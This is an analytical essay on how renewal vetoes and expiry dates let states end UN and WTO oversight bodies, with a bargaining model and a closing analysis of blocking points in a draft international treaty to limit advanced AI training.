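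Russia's offer suggests that it was willing to keep some observers, but only if the Council stopped treating Abkhazia as part of Georgia. The French ambassador, Jean-Maurice Ripert, pointed out that Russia had co-sponsored a text in February that also referred to resolution 1808. Georgia's representative said that Russia wanted no witnesses to its ceasefire breaches and that closing the mission would make Russian troop movements harder to document. He added that Russia had blocked an OSCE mission the month before, according to the UN (2009). The European Union had its own observers in Georgia, but they could not enter Abkhazia. Georgia's foreign ministry complained that the last international check on Russian forces in the breakaway regions was gone, Civil.ge reported.

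The Mali panel monitored sanctions on people who obstructed a 2015 peace agreement. In 2023 Mali's military government asked the Council to end the sanctions, and Russia said that the draft by France and the United Arab Emirates ignored this request. But Russia's own draft would also have kept the sanctions, for one final year, while abolishing the panel. Only Russia voted for its draft, Japan voted against it, and the other thirteen members abstained. The American representative, Robert Wood, said that Russia wanted to suppress the truth about Wagner, the Russian mercenary company then fighting alongside Mali's army.

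Russia's rival draft supports Wood's accusation, because a government that objected to the sanctions on Mali's behalf would have had little reason to keep them and remove only the people who reported on them. In its last report, earlier that month, the panel had expressed concern about patterns of sexual violence in the conflict, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russian Veto Puts Rights in Mali at Risk* (2023). The Council's three African members, Gabon, Ghana and Mozambique, voted for the text Russia vetoed, although Russia claimed to speak for African opinion. The sanctions and the panel both ended while UN peacekeepers were already leaving Mali.

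### North Korea

The North Korea panel is the closest match to the Mechanism. It was an expert body that the Council had repeatedly renewed without opposition, and it closed after its findings became awkward for Russia. Unlike the Mechanism, which had blamed Russia's ally, the panel was reporting on Russia itself.

The Council created the panel in 2009 to report on how states carried out and evaded the sanctions on North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. Its experts included Russian and Chinese nationals, who could already obstruct it from within because the panel published only what all its experts accepted, as 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) explains. In 2021 the Chinese expert took the unusual step of adding dissenting footnotes to a report, according to Crisis Group. Even so, the Council renewed the panel unanimously for fourteen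 years.

The war in Ukraine changed Russia's interest in the panel, since buying North Korean weapons broke sanctions that Russia had voted for. USIP's *With Russia’s U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?* traces Russia's anger to spring 2023, when the panel published a photograph of rail traffic between Russia and North Korea that it linked to Wagner. The panel's last report, in March 2024, contained much more about the two countries' arms trade.

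The United States proposed renewing the North Korea panel's mandate for another year. It postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March to allow more negotiation, but the delay apparently produced no new text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). Malta's representative said that the sponsors had already agreed to keep the panel's midterm report confidential and to link the renewal to a wider discussion of the sanctions. But Russia asked for the open-ended sanctions to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them, which would have allowed Russia to end them with a single veto.

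Russia's representative said that the sanctions had failed to achieve their aims and burdened ordinary North Koreans, and that the panel relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. The complaint about the sanctions is serious, and China shared it, but the veto ended only the panel's reporting and left the sanctions in force.

South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. Several governments made the same accusation in a joint statement published by the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN. Russia called such charges unfounded insinuations and said they proved that NATO members wanted to use the panel as a weapon against it. But in April 2025, Russia and North Korea both confirmed North Korea's military support for Russia. Russia may also have hoped to use the panel to bargain over the sanctions, much as the United States had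 used the Bosnia mission as a bargaining tool. No compromise followed, and the panel closed on 30 April 2024.

### The team outside the UN

In October 2024 eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which did not need the Council's permission, to continue the reporting. The states were the G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada), South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands.

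The team had published three reports by September 2026:

- In May 2025 it described arms transfers between North Korea and Russia, fuel deliveries far above the UN limit, and the deployment of more than 11,000 North Korean troops to Russia.
- In October 2025 it covered theft of cryptocurrency, espionage and North Koreans who obtained remote computing jobs by fraud.
- In September 2026 it estimated that North Korea had between 35,600 and 101,280 workers abroad, in at least 17 countries, and that they had earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

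The team's first report appeared thirteen months after the panel closed. The panel had reported twice a year on all the sanctions, while each team report covers one subject.

The team could write more freely about Russia and China. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) predicted this, but also warned that members might soften their findings to protect trade with China or talks with Russia. The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), does not appear to have softened its findings. It placed most of the overseas North Korean workers in China, accused the Russian government of disguising others as students, and reported that North Koreans were building military drones in Russian factories.

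The new team has no Russian or Chinese experts to dispute its findings. 38 North cites the view that such experts, though often inconvenient, had made the panel's agreed findings more powerful by challenging them. The new team relies on public sources and information from its member governments, and outsiders cannot check the governments' intelligence. Its highest estimate of the number of workers is almost three times its lowest. However, it gave 35 countries advance notice of the findings and included substantive replies in the report, which partly substitutes for internal dissent.

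The MSMT also has less standing than the panel. In its *Letter dated 29 May 2025* (2025), the eleven member states told the Council that the team "does not replace the Panel". That October they asked the Council to restore the panel at its former strength, according to the UK government's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*. Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (2026) reports that North Korea dismissed the team as a "ghost group", but the opinion of governments with no side in the dispute matters more. All eleven members are Western states or their partners in the Asia-Pacific region. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members seem to give the team less authority than a body with a Council mandate, and suggests admitting more members.

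Governments can still act on the team's findings through national sanctions. In October 2026 its members and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU measures over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The Lowy Institute thought the team could become a model for other deadlocks, but doubted that governments would punish violations they had ordered themselves.

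It is uncertain whether the panel's closure led to more violations. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) cites a June 2026 report by a human rights group in Seoul, which said that North Korea's banned coal and mineral exports had rebounded without UN oversight. But evasion was already widespread before the panel closed, and North Korea had by then gained a powerful partner in Russia, which needed weapons.

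### How rare is a renewal veto?

These cases are a biased sample, because a mandate that the Council renews on time attracts little attention. In 2025 the Council extended eight of its eleven peacekeeping operations and five of its eleven active political missions, according to the UN's annual summary of Council practice. The other three peacekeeping operations, in Kosovo, Kashmir and the Middle East, have no end date. None of that year's vetoes concerned a renewal.

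Russia vetoed four renewals from 2021 to 2025: two on aid to Syria, one on Mali and one on North Korea. Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) gives yearly counts of adopted resolutions, which add up to 251 for those five years. The thirteen missions extended in 2025 account for at least 30 per cent of that year's 44 resolutions. If the share was similar in the other years, the Council extended missions about 75 times over the whole period, or about nineteen times for each veto. The true veto rate was lower, because the 75 leave out renewals of sanctions panels and other authorisations.

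A small risk at each vote can add up. If every renewal had a one-in-twenty chance of a veto, a body that needed renewing each year would have about a 40 per cent chance of being vetoed within ten years. In practice, most missions face almost no risk, while a body that reports on a permanent member or its ally faces much more. Russia took part in all thirteen renewal vetoes from 2009 to 2025.

A count of vetoes also leaves out the mandates that members shorten or weaken to avoid one. In September 2026 the Council extended the panel on Sudan by only about two months, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*. Such short extensions let a body continue its work, but its mandate comes up for another vote, and a possible veto, sooner.

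### Attempts to make vetoes costlier

In April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly decided to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. The state that cast the veto has to hear the criticism and can explain itself, but the Assembly cannot overturn it.

Two older proposals ask for voluntary restraint. France and Mexico want the permanent members to agree together not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocities. France's original 2013 proposal made an exception for a permanent member's vital interests, which a government could probably have invoked in many of the disputes described here. A 2015 code of conduct asks every state to promise not to vote against credible Council action to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than a hundred states support each proposal. But France and Britain are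 the only permanent members to have signed the code, and neither has cast a veto since 1989.

The code could plausibly have covered the Mechanism, which investigated war crimes, but it would be much harder to apply to a panel on North Korea's weapons trade.

There is little sign that any of these measures has protected a mandate. Russia vetoed mandate renewals twice in the two years before the Assembly's decision and four times in the two years after. According to the UN, speakers in a later Assembly debate noted fewer vetoes in 2025 than in 2024, but that may only mean that sponsors called fewer votes on drafts that were sure to be vetoed.

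The Assembly's debate also tends to come too late. Mali's sanctions expired the day after the veto. The North Korea panel was a better test of whether a debate could change the outcome, because it still had a month left when Russia vetoed its renewal. The Assembly held its debate within that month, but Russia did not change its position and the panel closed on schedule.

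## Why does an expiry date favour the state that wants to block, and which rules change that?

In bargaining theory, the default outcome is what happens if the parties fail to agree. For a body with an end date, the default outcome is closure. A few invented numbers show how much this helps a state that wants the body gone.

### A small bargaining model

Suppose the Council can end up with a strong investigative body, a weakened one or none. The values used here are invented for illustration. Most members value the three outcomes at 10, 4 and 0. One permanent member, whose ally the body may accuse, values them at −10, −2 and 0. The majority proposes a renewal, the permanent member accepts or vetoes it, and each side chooses whatever it values more.

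| If the members do not agree | Weakened body's value to the blocking state | Result | Majority gets | Blocking state gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The body closes | −2 | No body | 0 | 0 |
| The body closes | +1 | Weakened body | 4 | +1 |
| The body continues | −2 or +1 | Strong body | 10 | −10 |

When the body has an end date, the blocking state compares every proposal with closure. Closure is worth 0 to it, the strong body −10 and the weakened body −2, so it vetoes both versions and the body closes. Now suppose the weakened body is worth +1 to it, perhaps because that body would report mainly on the ally's enemies. The blocking state then accepts the weakened body but still vetoes the strong one. The majority proposes the weakened body because it values that body at 4 and closure at 0.

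If the body continues by default, the blocking state has to propose any change. The majority opposes weakening or closing the body, so it votes no and the body survives at full strength. The states' preferences are the same as under an expiry date, but disagreement now leaves the body in place.

The shrinking renewals of cross-border aid resemble the middle row of the table, since the majority repeatedly accepted Russia's terms rather than get no renewal. But seven members voted against Russia's final draft to renew the Mechanism, even though Russia had just vetoed the alternative. They probably thought Russia's version was worse than no Mechanism. One open border crossing still lets in food, but an investigator who has to withhold most findings may do more harm than good by appearing to have found nothing.

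The model also leaves out the embarrassment of casting a veto. If that embarrassment lowered the blocking state's payoff by 3, the state would accept the weakened body, which it values at −2. It would accept the strong body only if the embarrassment lowered its payoff by more than 10, which may explain why the General Assembly's debates after vetoes have not rescued any mandate.

### Agenda setters and veto players

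The standard model of this kind comes from American school budgets. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes an official who wants to spend as much as possible and puts a budget to a referendum. Voters can only accept it or take a fall-back that the law has already fixed. The worse the fall-back is for them, the larger the budget the official can get approved. If the fall-back is no money at all, they will approve a larger budget than most of them want. In Oregon, the fall-back depended on what a district had spent in 1916, so it varied widely between districts.

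In the Security Council, the sponsors of a renewal make the proposal, as the official does, but they cannot use the fall-back as an effective threat. If the renewal fails, the mechanism closes, and the state they most need to persuade is content with that outcome.

The same logic applies to outcomes between a strong body and none. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) restates the model with a loss that grows with the square of the distance from each side's ideal. Let 0 stand for no body, and suppose the vetoing state would most like a body of strength 1. Its loss is then 1 with either no body or a body of strength 2, so it accepts anything up to 2. A majority that wants strength 5 therefore gets 2. If the vetoing state's ideal were instead 0, the majority would get no body.

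The political scientist George Tsebelis calls the actors who must agree to a change "veto players". In *Veto Players* (2002) he uses "winset" for the outcomes that all of them would accept in place of the status quo, and adds that "default outcome" would be a more exact term than "status quo". The two differed for the Mechanism on 17 November 2017, when the status quo was a working investigation but the default outcome was its closure at midnight.

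An end date does this much damage only when a member has a veto. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) analyses voting rules under which no single member can block a decision. Under those rules, in disputes over how to divide benefits, whoever controls the proposals gets nearly its favourite outcome whatever the default, if there are enough rounds of voting.

Repeated rounds can also help the state with the veto. According to *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022), a player with a veto has reason to reject an offer it prefers to the status quo if it expects a better one later. The sponsors therefore cannot tell from one veto whether a weakened body is worth −2 or +1 to their opponent. But the paper finds that a patient proposer can sometimes overcome this, for instance by first making a modest offer that only the most reluctant opponents would accept.

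### Why a state might refuse a permanent body

An open-ended mandate needs no renewal, and any permanent member can veto a resolution to close the body. The international lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto". But a permanent member can also veto the body's creation, and *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) argues that the difficulty of undoing a resolution makes members wary of allowing it.

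Suppose a permanent member does not know whom a proposed body will blame. It values a year of findings against its ally's enemies at +6 and a year of findings against its ally at −10. It thinks the two are equally likely, looks five years ahead, and will learn during the first year which kind of findings the body will produce.

- An open-ended body has an expected value of −2 a year, which is half of 6 minus half of 10. Over five years that comes to −10, so the state vetoes it.
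- A one-year trial also has an expected value of −2 in its first year. Afterwards the state will renew the body only if the findings suit it, which gives an even chance of four more years at +6. That chance is worth +12, so the whole trial is worth +10 and the state votes for it.

A two-year trial would be worth +5 to this state and a three-year trial exactly 0, so the sponsors could ask for more than one year but not more than three. The length the state would accept depends heavily on how likely it thinks findings against its ally are. It would accept an open-ended body if it put that chance at 37.5 per cent or less, and a one-year trial at up to 75 per cent.

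The one-year trial is worth 30 to the majority, which is 10 for the first year plus an even chance of another 40. Insisting on a permanent body would get the majority nothing. But the trial has a serious drawback, because the body will be renewed only if it blames the side that the permanent member wants blamed.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon identified a related drawback of permanence. He treats cooperation as two linked problems, bargaining over a deal and then enforcing it. If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement is easier because a state that cheats has more to lose. But they will also have to live with the terms for longer, so they have more reason to hold out for better ones. States could therefore take longer to agree on an open-ended mandate, even if none of them refuses it outright.

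End dates are common in treaties for much the same reasons. Most of the 234 randomly sampled agreements in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) have a limited duration. The paper's main example is the 1962 coffee agreement, which divided exports among producing countries. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term let them all sign, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Koremenos thinks the United States would quite likely have stayed out of an indefinite agreement.

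In her coffee case, the main parties still wanted a new agreement each time one expired, so the end date only reopened the terms. When the Mechanism's mandate expired in November 2017, however, one party with a veto was satisfied with no agreement.

### Does the vote of 2015 fit?

The Council's unanimous vote to create the Mechanism for one year fits the trial model fairly well. At the UN Security Council's *7501st meeting* (2015), Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, treated the outcome as open, saying that the question of who had used chlorine "remains unanswered" and that he expected impartial work. Syria's representative denied that the army had ever used chemical weapons and accused ISIL and the Nusrah Front of using them, according to the United Nations (2015). If Russia believed Syria's account, it could hope for useful findings.

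It also had good reason to fear the opposite. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, reminded the meeting that 32 witnesses had seen or heard helicopters just before attacks, and her French colleague said that only one side had helicopters. A state that expected unwelcome findings but was not sure of them would be likely to accept a trial period and refuse a permanent body.

This evidence is circumstantial. Churkin did not mention the time limit in his speech, and one year is an ordinary length for a Council mandate. Russia's next decision fits the model less well. In November 2016, after three findings against Syrian forces, Russia voted to renew the Mechanism, although the model predicts a veto. Perhaps those findings had done Russia little harm so far, because it could still block any sanctions based on them, as it did three months later.

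Russia had also accepted open-ended duties for Syria in 2013, when it voted for resolution 2118, but the alternative then was American and French air strikes. If a state's payoff is −15 from refusing a permanent body and −10 from accepting one, it does better to accept. States may therefore agree to permanent oversight when having none looks worse.

### Five ways to change the default

Security Council Report (2026) expects the veto to keep its current form for the foreseeable future. Reformers would therefore have to write any protection against a blocked renewal into the mandate or set up the investigative body outside the Council.

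| Rule | Likely effect in November 2017 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended mandate | The Mechanism continues unless nine members vote to close it and no permanent member objects | One permanent member can keep a bad body alive |
| Renewal by nine votes, with no veto | The Mechanism continues, since the renewal drafts received eleven or twelve votes | The majority can bend the body to its wishes |
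| Reverse consensus | The Mechanism continues unless all fifteen members agree to stop it | Members can hardly ever close or correct the body |
| A party to the dispute may not vote | Uncertain, since Russia could deny being a party | Members can accuse a rival in order to remove its vote |
| A seat in another organisation | Russia's veto in the Council has no effect | The body has weaker powers and a disputed legal basis |

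Giving an investigation no end date is risky because one permanent member could gain control of it, use it to serve its own interests, and veto every attempt to shut it down. If the investigation had an end date, the other members could let it lapse. Something similar happened with the sanctions that the Council imposed on Iraq around the Gulf War of 1991. They had no end date, and, as Galbraith notes, the United States could prevent the Council from easing them.

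Caron's remedy, first published in 1993, was to write a special voting rule into a resolution so that a large majority could end it without a veto. Under such a rule, Russia could not have closed the Mechanism alone, and no single supporter could have kept it open. This is probably the best protection against both dangers, but permanent members would have to give up power. When Caron suggested the idea to a lawyer at one of their missions, the reaction was "quick and dismissive", according to Opinio Juris' *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (2015).

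The Council did reverse the default for the nuclear deal with Iran. Resolution 2231 provided for lifting UN sanctions, but let any state in the deal complain that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. Thirty days after a complaint, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which a permanent member could block with a veto. In September 2025 Russia and China tried to extend the sanctions relief for six months. The Council rejected their draft, so the sanctions were due to return that weekend (UN News, *Resolution to avoid ‘snapback’ of UN sanctions on Iran fails*, 2025).

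The same clause had failed in 2020 because members disagreed about who could use it. The United States had left the deal but argued that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Indonesia's ambassador, then the Council's president, replied that members had no consensus and that he could take no further action, according to NTI's *UN Security Council*. A clause that reverses the default therefore has to specify who may invoke it and whether a state can lose that right.

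Barring an interested party from voting would be fair in principle, but it would have worked badly for the Mechanism. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in decisions on peaceful settlement, so it doesn't cover every renewal. Even a broader rule would have applied most clearly to Syria, the accused state, which had no seat on the Council. Members would have had to decide whether Russia's military alliance with Syria made Russia a party too. Such a rule would fit the North Korea panel better, because that panel was reporting on Russia's own conduct.

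Governments have tried only one of the five options for attribution in Syria, which was to move the work to another organisation, the OPCW.

An end date can also influence a body long before anyone vetoes its renewal. Galbraith points out that people who want their mandate renewed have a reason to pay attention to each permanent member's concerns. The Mechanism's leaders evidently resisted this pressure, since they blamed Syria three weeks before their mandate ran out. More cautious officials might not have, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether investigators had softened a finding to get their mandate renewed.

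### The trade court without judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) offers a practical test of reverse consensus. A panel of experts rules on a trade dispute, and the members adopt the ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so the loser cannot block it. But this rule does not apply if one of the parties appeals first, as USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) mentions.

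Appeals in WTO disputes go to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. Its members serve fixed terms, and the WTO appoints their successors by ordinary consensus, so a single government can keep the seats empty. Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* explains that the Trump administration blocked appointments as members retired, and that the Biden administration did not reverse this. According to the European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), WTO members have had no guarantee of binding, two-stage dispute settlement since 11 December 2019.

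On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

A government that loses a World Trade Organization case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The United States did this in February 2026 with a ruling on its own tax credits, while blocking appointments to the body for the 95th time, as Kanth reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026). If neither side appeals, the ruling is still adopted unless every member agrees to reject it, a rule known as reverse consensus, but the losing government can prevent this by appealing.

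The United States complains that the Appellate Body went beyond its task. It says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 in which the judges departed from the WTO agreements, and that the members never corrected this. Whether or not those examples are sound, the complaint exposes a weakness of reverse consensus, because a government that thought a ruling wrong could not stop its adoption and so had more reason to target the judges. The other members reply that talks on reform do not justify leaving the seats empty.

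Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. Like the sanctions monitoring team that eleven states formed for North Korea, this arrangement avoids the blockage only for governments willing to join.

### Mandate, staff, budget and access

A shared oversight body, whether for chemical weapons or under an AI treaty, needs a mandate, staff, money and access to what it inspects. An opponent can try to block any of these. Russia ended the Mechanism by vetoing the renewal of its mandate, and the United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments to it. In 2018, opponents of attribution at the OPCW came close to obstructing it through the budget. Syria kept the later investigators out of the country until Assad fell, although their mandate had no end date.

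Each point has its own default, and protecting one does little for the others. A treaty could keep officials in post until their successors arrive, which would have left the Appellate Body with judges. It could also continue the previous year's budget if members fail to agree on a new one. In the model in *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014), a shared public good receives more money when its funding continues by default than when the parties must agree on it each time. But a budget that nobody can change may waste money. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, a later paper by Bowen and colleagues, includes sunset provisions among the ways to restore flexibility.

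Access is the hardest to protect this way, because investigators stay out unless someone lets them in. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235 (2015)* demanded "full access to all locations, individuals, and materials" that the Mechanism reasonably considered relevant, but attached no automatic penalty to a refusal. The Council could have told the investigators to treat an unexplained refusal as evidence against the party responsible. That would not have got them into a Syrian airbase, but it would have made keeping them out more damaging to the party that refused.

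## Who could end the oversight body in current proposals for shared AI control?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty with a voting rule for almost every decision. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far more capable than people as a threat to human survival. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition of states that would stop anyone from building such AI until researchers know how to do so safely. No government has proposed the text, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

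### The rules of the draft treaty

The treaty would create a Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, to track AI chips, monitor data centres and set detailed limits. An Executive Council would supervise it, with the United States and China as the only initial members. The Council would act by consensus, and each member could also veto the Technical Body's decisions.

The draft's main limits are on training, the computation that produces a new AI model or changes an existing one. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval.

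| Decision | Rule in the draft | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | The treaty continues |
| Withdrawal | Any party may leave on 12 months' notice | Neither can stop the other from leaving |
| Amendments | Council consensus | The text stays as it is |
| Budget | Council consensus | The Technical Body has no new budget |
| Director-General | The Council appoints for four years, renewable once | The post falls vacant when the term ends |
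| Emergency change to a limit | The Director-General acts alone | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Council consensus | No inspection takes place |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | The training does not start |

The treaty has no end date, so neither country could close the Technical Body by vetoing its renewal, as Russia did with the Joint Investigative Mechanism. Either could leave, though, if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk, and no one else would judge whether that was true. A departing state would have to remove or disable its large groups of AI chips under supervision, but it is hard to see who would make a great power do this. The paper proposing the treaty notes that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue its nuclear programme,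 and that the United States withdrew in 2019 from a missile treaty that also had unlimited duration. The draft does not explain how a Council of two would work after one member left.

Money and staff are easier to block. The draft has no rule for continuing the previous year's budget, and the Council's members are the only states that fund the Technical Body. Either member could therefore cut off its funding without leaving the treaty. Neither could dismiss a Director-General alone, since a recall also needs consensus, but either could refuse a second term. A Director-General who wanted a second term would therefore have a reason to avoid offending either government.

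The emergency rule comes closest to a renewal veto. Suppose researchers discover how to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual computation. The Director-General could immediately lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. After thirty days the old threshold would return unless both Council members approved the new one, so a government that wanted to use the discovery would only have to withhold approval and wait. The draft does not say whether the Director-General could issue the same change again.

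Keeping an old limit can also allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after two years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that once needed nine times as much computation. The treaty should slow this progress by restricting the research behind it, but any progress that continued would loosen the limit unless both countries agreed to tighten it.

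### Why the authors chose a veto

Their main reason is political. The United States and China lead in AI, no agreement would work without them, and the authors think the decision rules should reflect that. They also want few governments on the Council because the treaty is easier to adapt if fewer have to agree. They see consensus on amendments as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. They worry that overzealous officials might impose pointless restrictions on the public, and see careful review as a safeguard.

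The political argument for a veto over new obligations is strong, because a government that feared its rival might one day rewrite the limits would probably not join. The argument is less convincing for a veto over inspections, which only check whether a state is keeping promises it has already made.

The proposal describes its inspections of suspected sites as modelled on the "challenge inspections" of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it reverses the voting rule. Under Article IX of the Convention, an inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state facing it may vote. All five permanent members of the Security Council have accepted this rule, so great powers do not always insist on a veto over inspections of their own territory. However, accepting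 the rule is easier than submitting to an inspection, and no member used the procedure even against Assad's Syria.

With only two countries on the AI treaty's Council, the Convention's rule would let either one inspect the other on request. That could lead to harassment or industrial espionage. But the draft already limits challenge inspections to twenty a year in each country and requires inspectors to protect sensitive information. Those safeguards would remain without the consensus requirement.

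### A suspected data centre

Suppose the Technical Body's inspectors suspect that a data centre in China is training a model above the legal limit, and China objects. The rules would be the same for an American site.

1. **Checks at the site.** If China has declared the data centre, inspectors already have continuous access. The Technical Body can order a pause in training, or have the chips switched off if it cannot verify their use. China can veto the order to pause. Whether it can also veto the judgement that verification has failed depends on whether that judgement counts as a "decision", which the draft leaves open.
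2. **Questions.** The United States can raise a formal concern. China must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. It cannot block the question, though it can give a useless answer.
3. **A challenge inspection.** If the suspected work is at an undeclared site, inspectors need the Council's approval. China can refuse it, because the draft does not exclude the accused state from the vote.
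4. **The choice of inspectors.** If China allows the inspection, it must open the site within 24 hours. But the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection both have to approve the team, so China can still reject particular inspectors.
5. **A finding.** The Council determines whether China has broken the treaty, and China can block that too. It cannot keep the evidence from Washington, because the Technical Body must give both countries everything it receives or produces.
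6. **Penalties.** The Council can order extra monitoring, make a state give up chips or call for sanctions, but only after it has found a violation. China's veto therefore prevents all of these measures. The United States could still impose sanctions of its own.
7. **Force.** Any party with credible evidence may take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotaging computers to military strikes. It does not need the Council's permission, so China has nothing to veto. The Council reviews the action afterwards, when the United States could block a finding that it had acted wrongly.

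China could therefore stop the coalition from inspecting an undeclared site or officially blaming China, but it could not stop the United States from collecting evidence or acting alone. In Syria, the Mechanism closed, and nothing in its mandate allowed another state to step in. The AI treaty, by contrast, would continue after a deadlock, and the accuser would have to choose between tolerating the suspected violation and punishing it without a common finding.

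The draft sets deadlines of hours and days so that governments might wait for a ruling before using force. But a Council member with something to hide could block the ruling. Enforcement would then depend mainly on the threat of force, which is not very credible against China or the United States. The draft's precedents are the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Under the draft, parties should not treat a measured strike as a provocation, but a nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed could hardly be relied on to comply.

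The United States would have one milder form of pressure. Its inspectors could refuse to approve any Chinese training run above 10²² FLOP, an amount of computation that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in about a week in 2025. This would delay a large part of China's lawful AI development until China allowed the inspection. But China could retaliate in the same way, and a government whose secret project was close to success might not mind delays to its legal ones.

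If the data centre were in a third country, that country would have no veto, but an inspection would still need both Council members to agree. Either member could use its veto to protect an ally, as Russia did for Syria. The Council may also take in more members, each with a veto. If every member had an independent one-in-twenty chance of objecting to an inspection, two members would block about one inspection in ten, and five would block more than one in five.

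### Stopping a project and stopping its inspectors

The draft treaty includes one veto that limits AI development and another that limits oversight of it. An inspector can stop an AI project by withholding approval for a training run, while a Council member can block an inspection of a project by refusing it.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, recommend the first kind of veto as a basic tool of AI governance. They are concerned with the military use of AI research, and argue that universities and companies produce ethics statements and impact assessments but give nobody the authority to stop a harmful use. They propose committees with a legally protected power to block the transfer or deployment of research, but not the research itself or its publication. A committee could act only on set grounds, such as credible evidence of military integration or a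 breach of international law. It would decide collectively, and its decisions could be appealed. People from the communities most exposed to these uses would have binding votes.

The paper includes a small model of why ethics reviews fail without such a power. Responsibility is spread over *n* actors, and the enforceable share is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*, where α is the chance that each actor coordinates with the others. With the paper's default values of six actors and α = 0.95, this is about 13 per cent. Competition also discourages restraint, which has an equilibrium of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the default values. In the model, even a fully documented ethics review would therefore prevent only about 2 per cent of the harm (0.13 × 0.15).

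A veto raises the first number to 1 and the second to whatever level the veto enforces. If that level is 0.9, the veto prevents 90 per cent of the harm. This result follows directly from the model's assumptions that the committee will use its power well and that nobody can disable it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, however, that hostile actors might capture the committee.

The paper's appendix also treats the International Atomic Energy Agency's right to inspect nuclear sites as similar to a veto, but inspectors can discover a violation without having any power to stop it. A state that keeps them out may also prevent the discovery.

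A project veto can also do harm, because the draft treaty lets American and Chinese inspectors each refuse a harmless medical model without having to give reasons. The Technical Body can exempt safe uses, but a Council member can veto the exemption. A wrongly blocked project can usually start later, whereas a state that wrongly blocks an inspection may gain time to finish a dangerous model or remove the evidence.

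Scher and colleagues mention an option that would combine the two kinds of veto more usefully. Manufacturers could build AI chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep running. If a state left the treaty, the others could stop renewing approval and its chips would shut down. The end date would then apply to the chips instead of the inspectors. Scher and colleagues left this option out of the draft, which they limited to minimal deterrence, and a government would have good reason to hesitate before giving a rival the power to shut down its data centres. But if the others could also withhold approval from a state that refused an inspection, an accused state would have much more to lose by refusing.

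### What exists or is planned

The European Union's oversight of AI companies has a much firmer basis. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have no end date. To remove them, the Commission would have to propose a new law, and the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments would have to pass it. A company can challenge a decision in court but cannot veto it, and the Commission can fine a company for refusing access to a model.

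This works because the Commission has authority over companies that want to sell in Europe. It has no comparable authority over a foreign government's secret data centre, so the AI Act does not solve the problem the draft treaty addresses.

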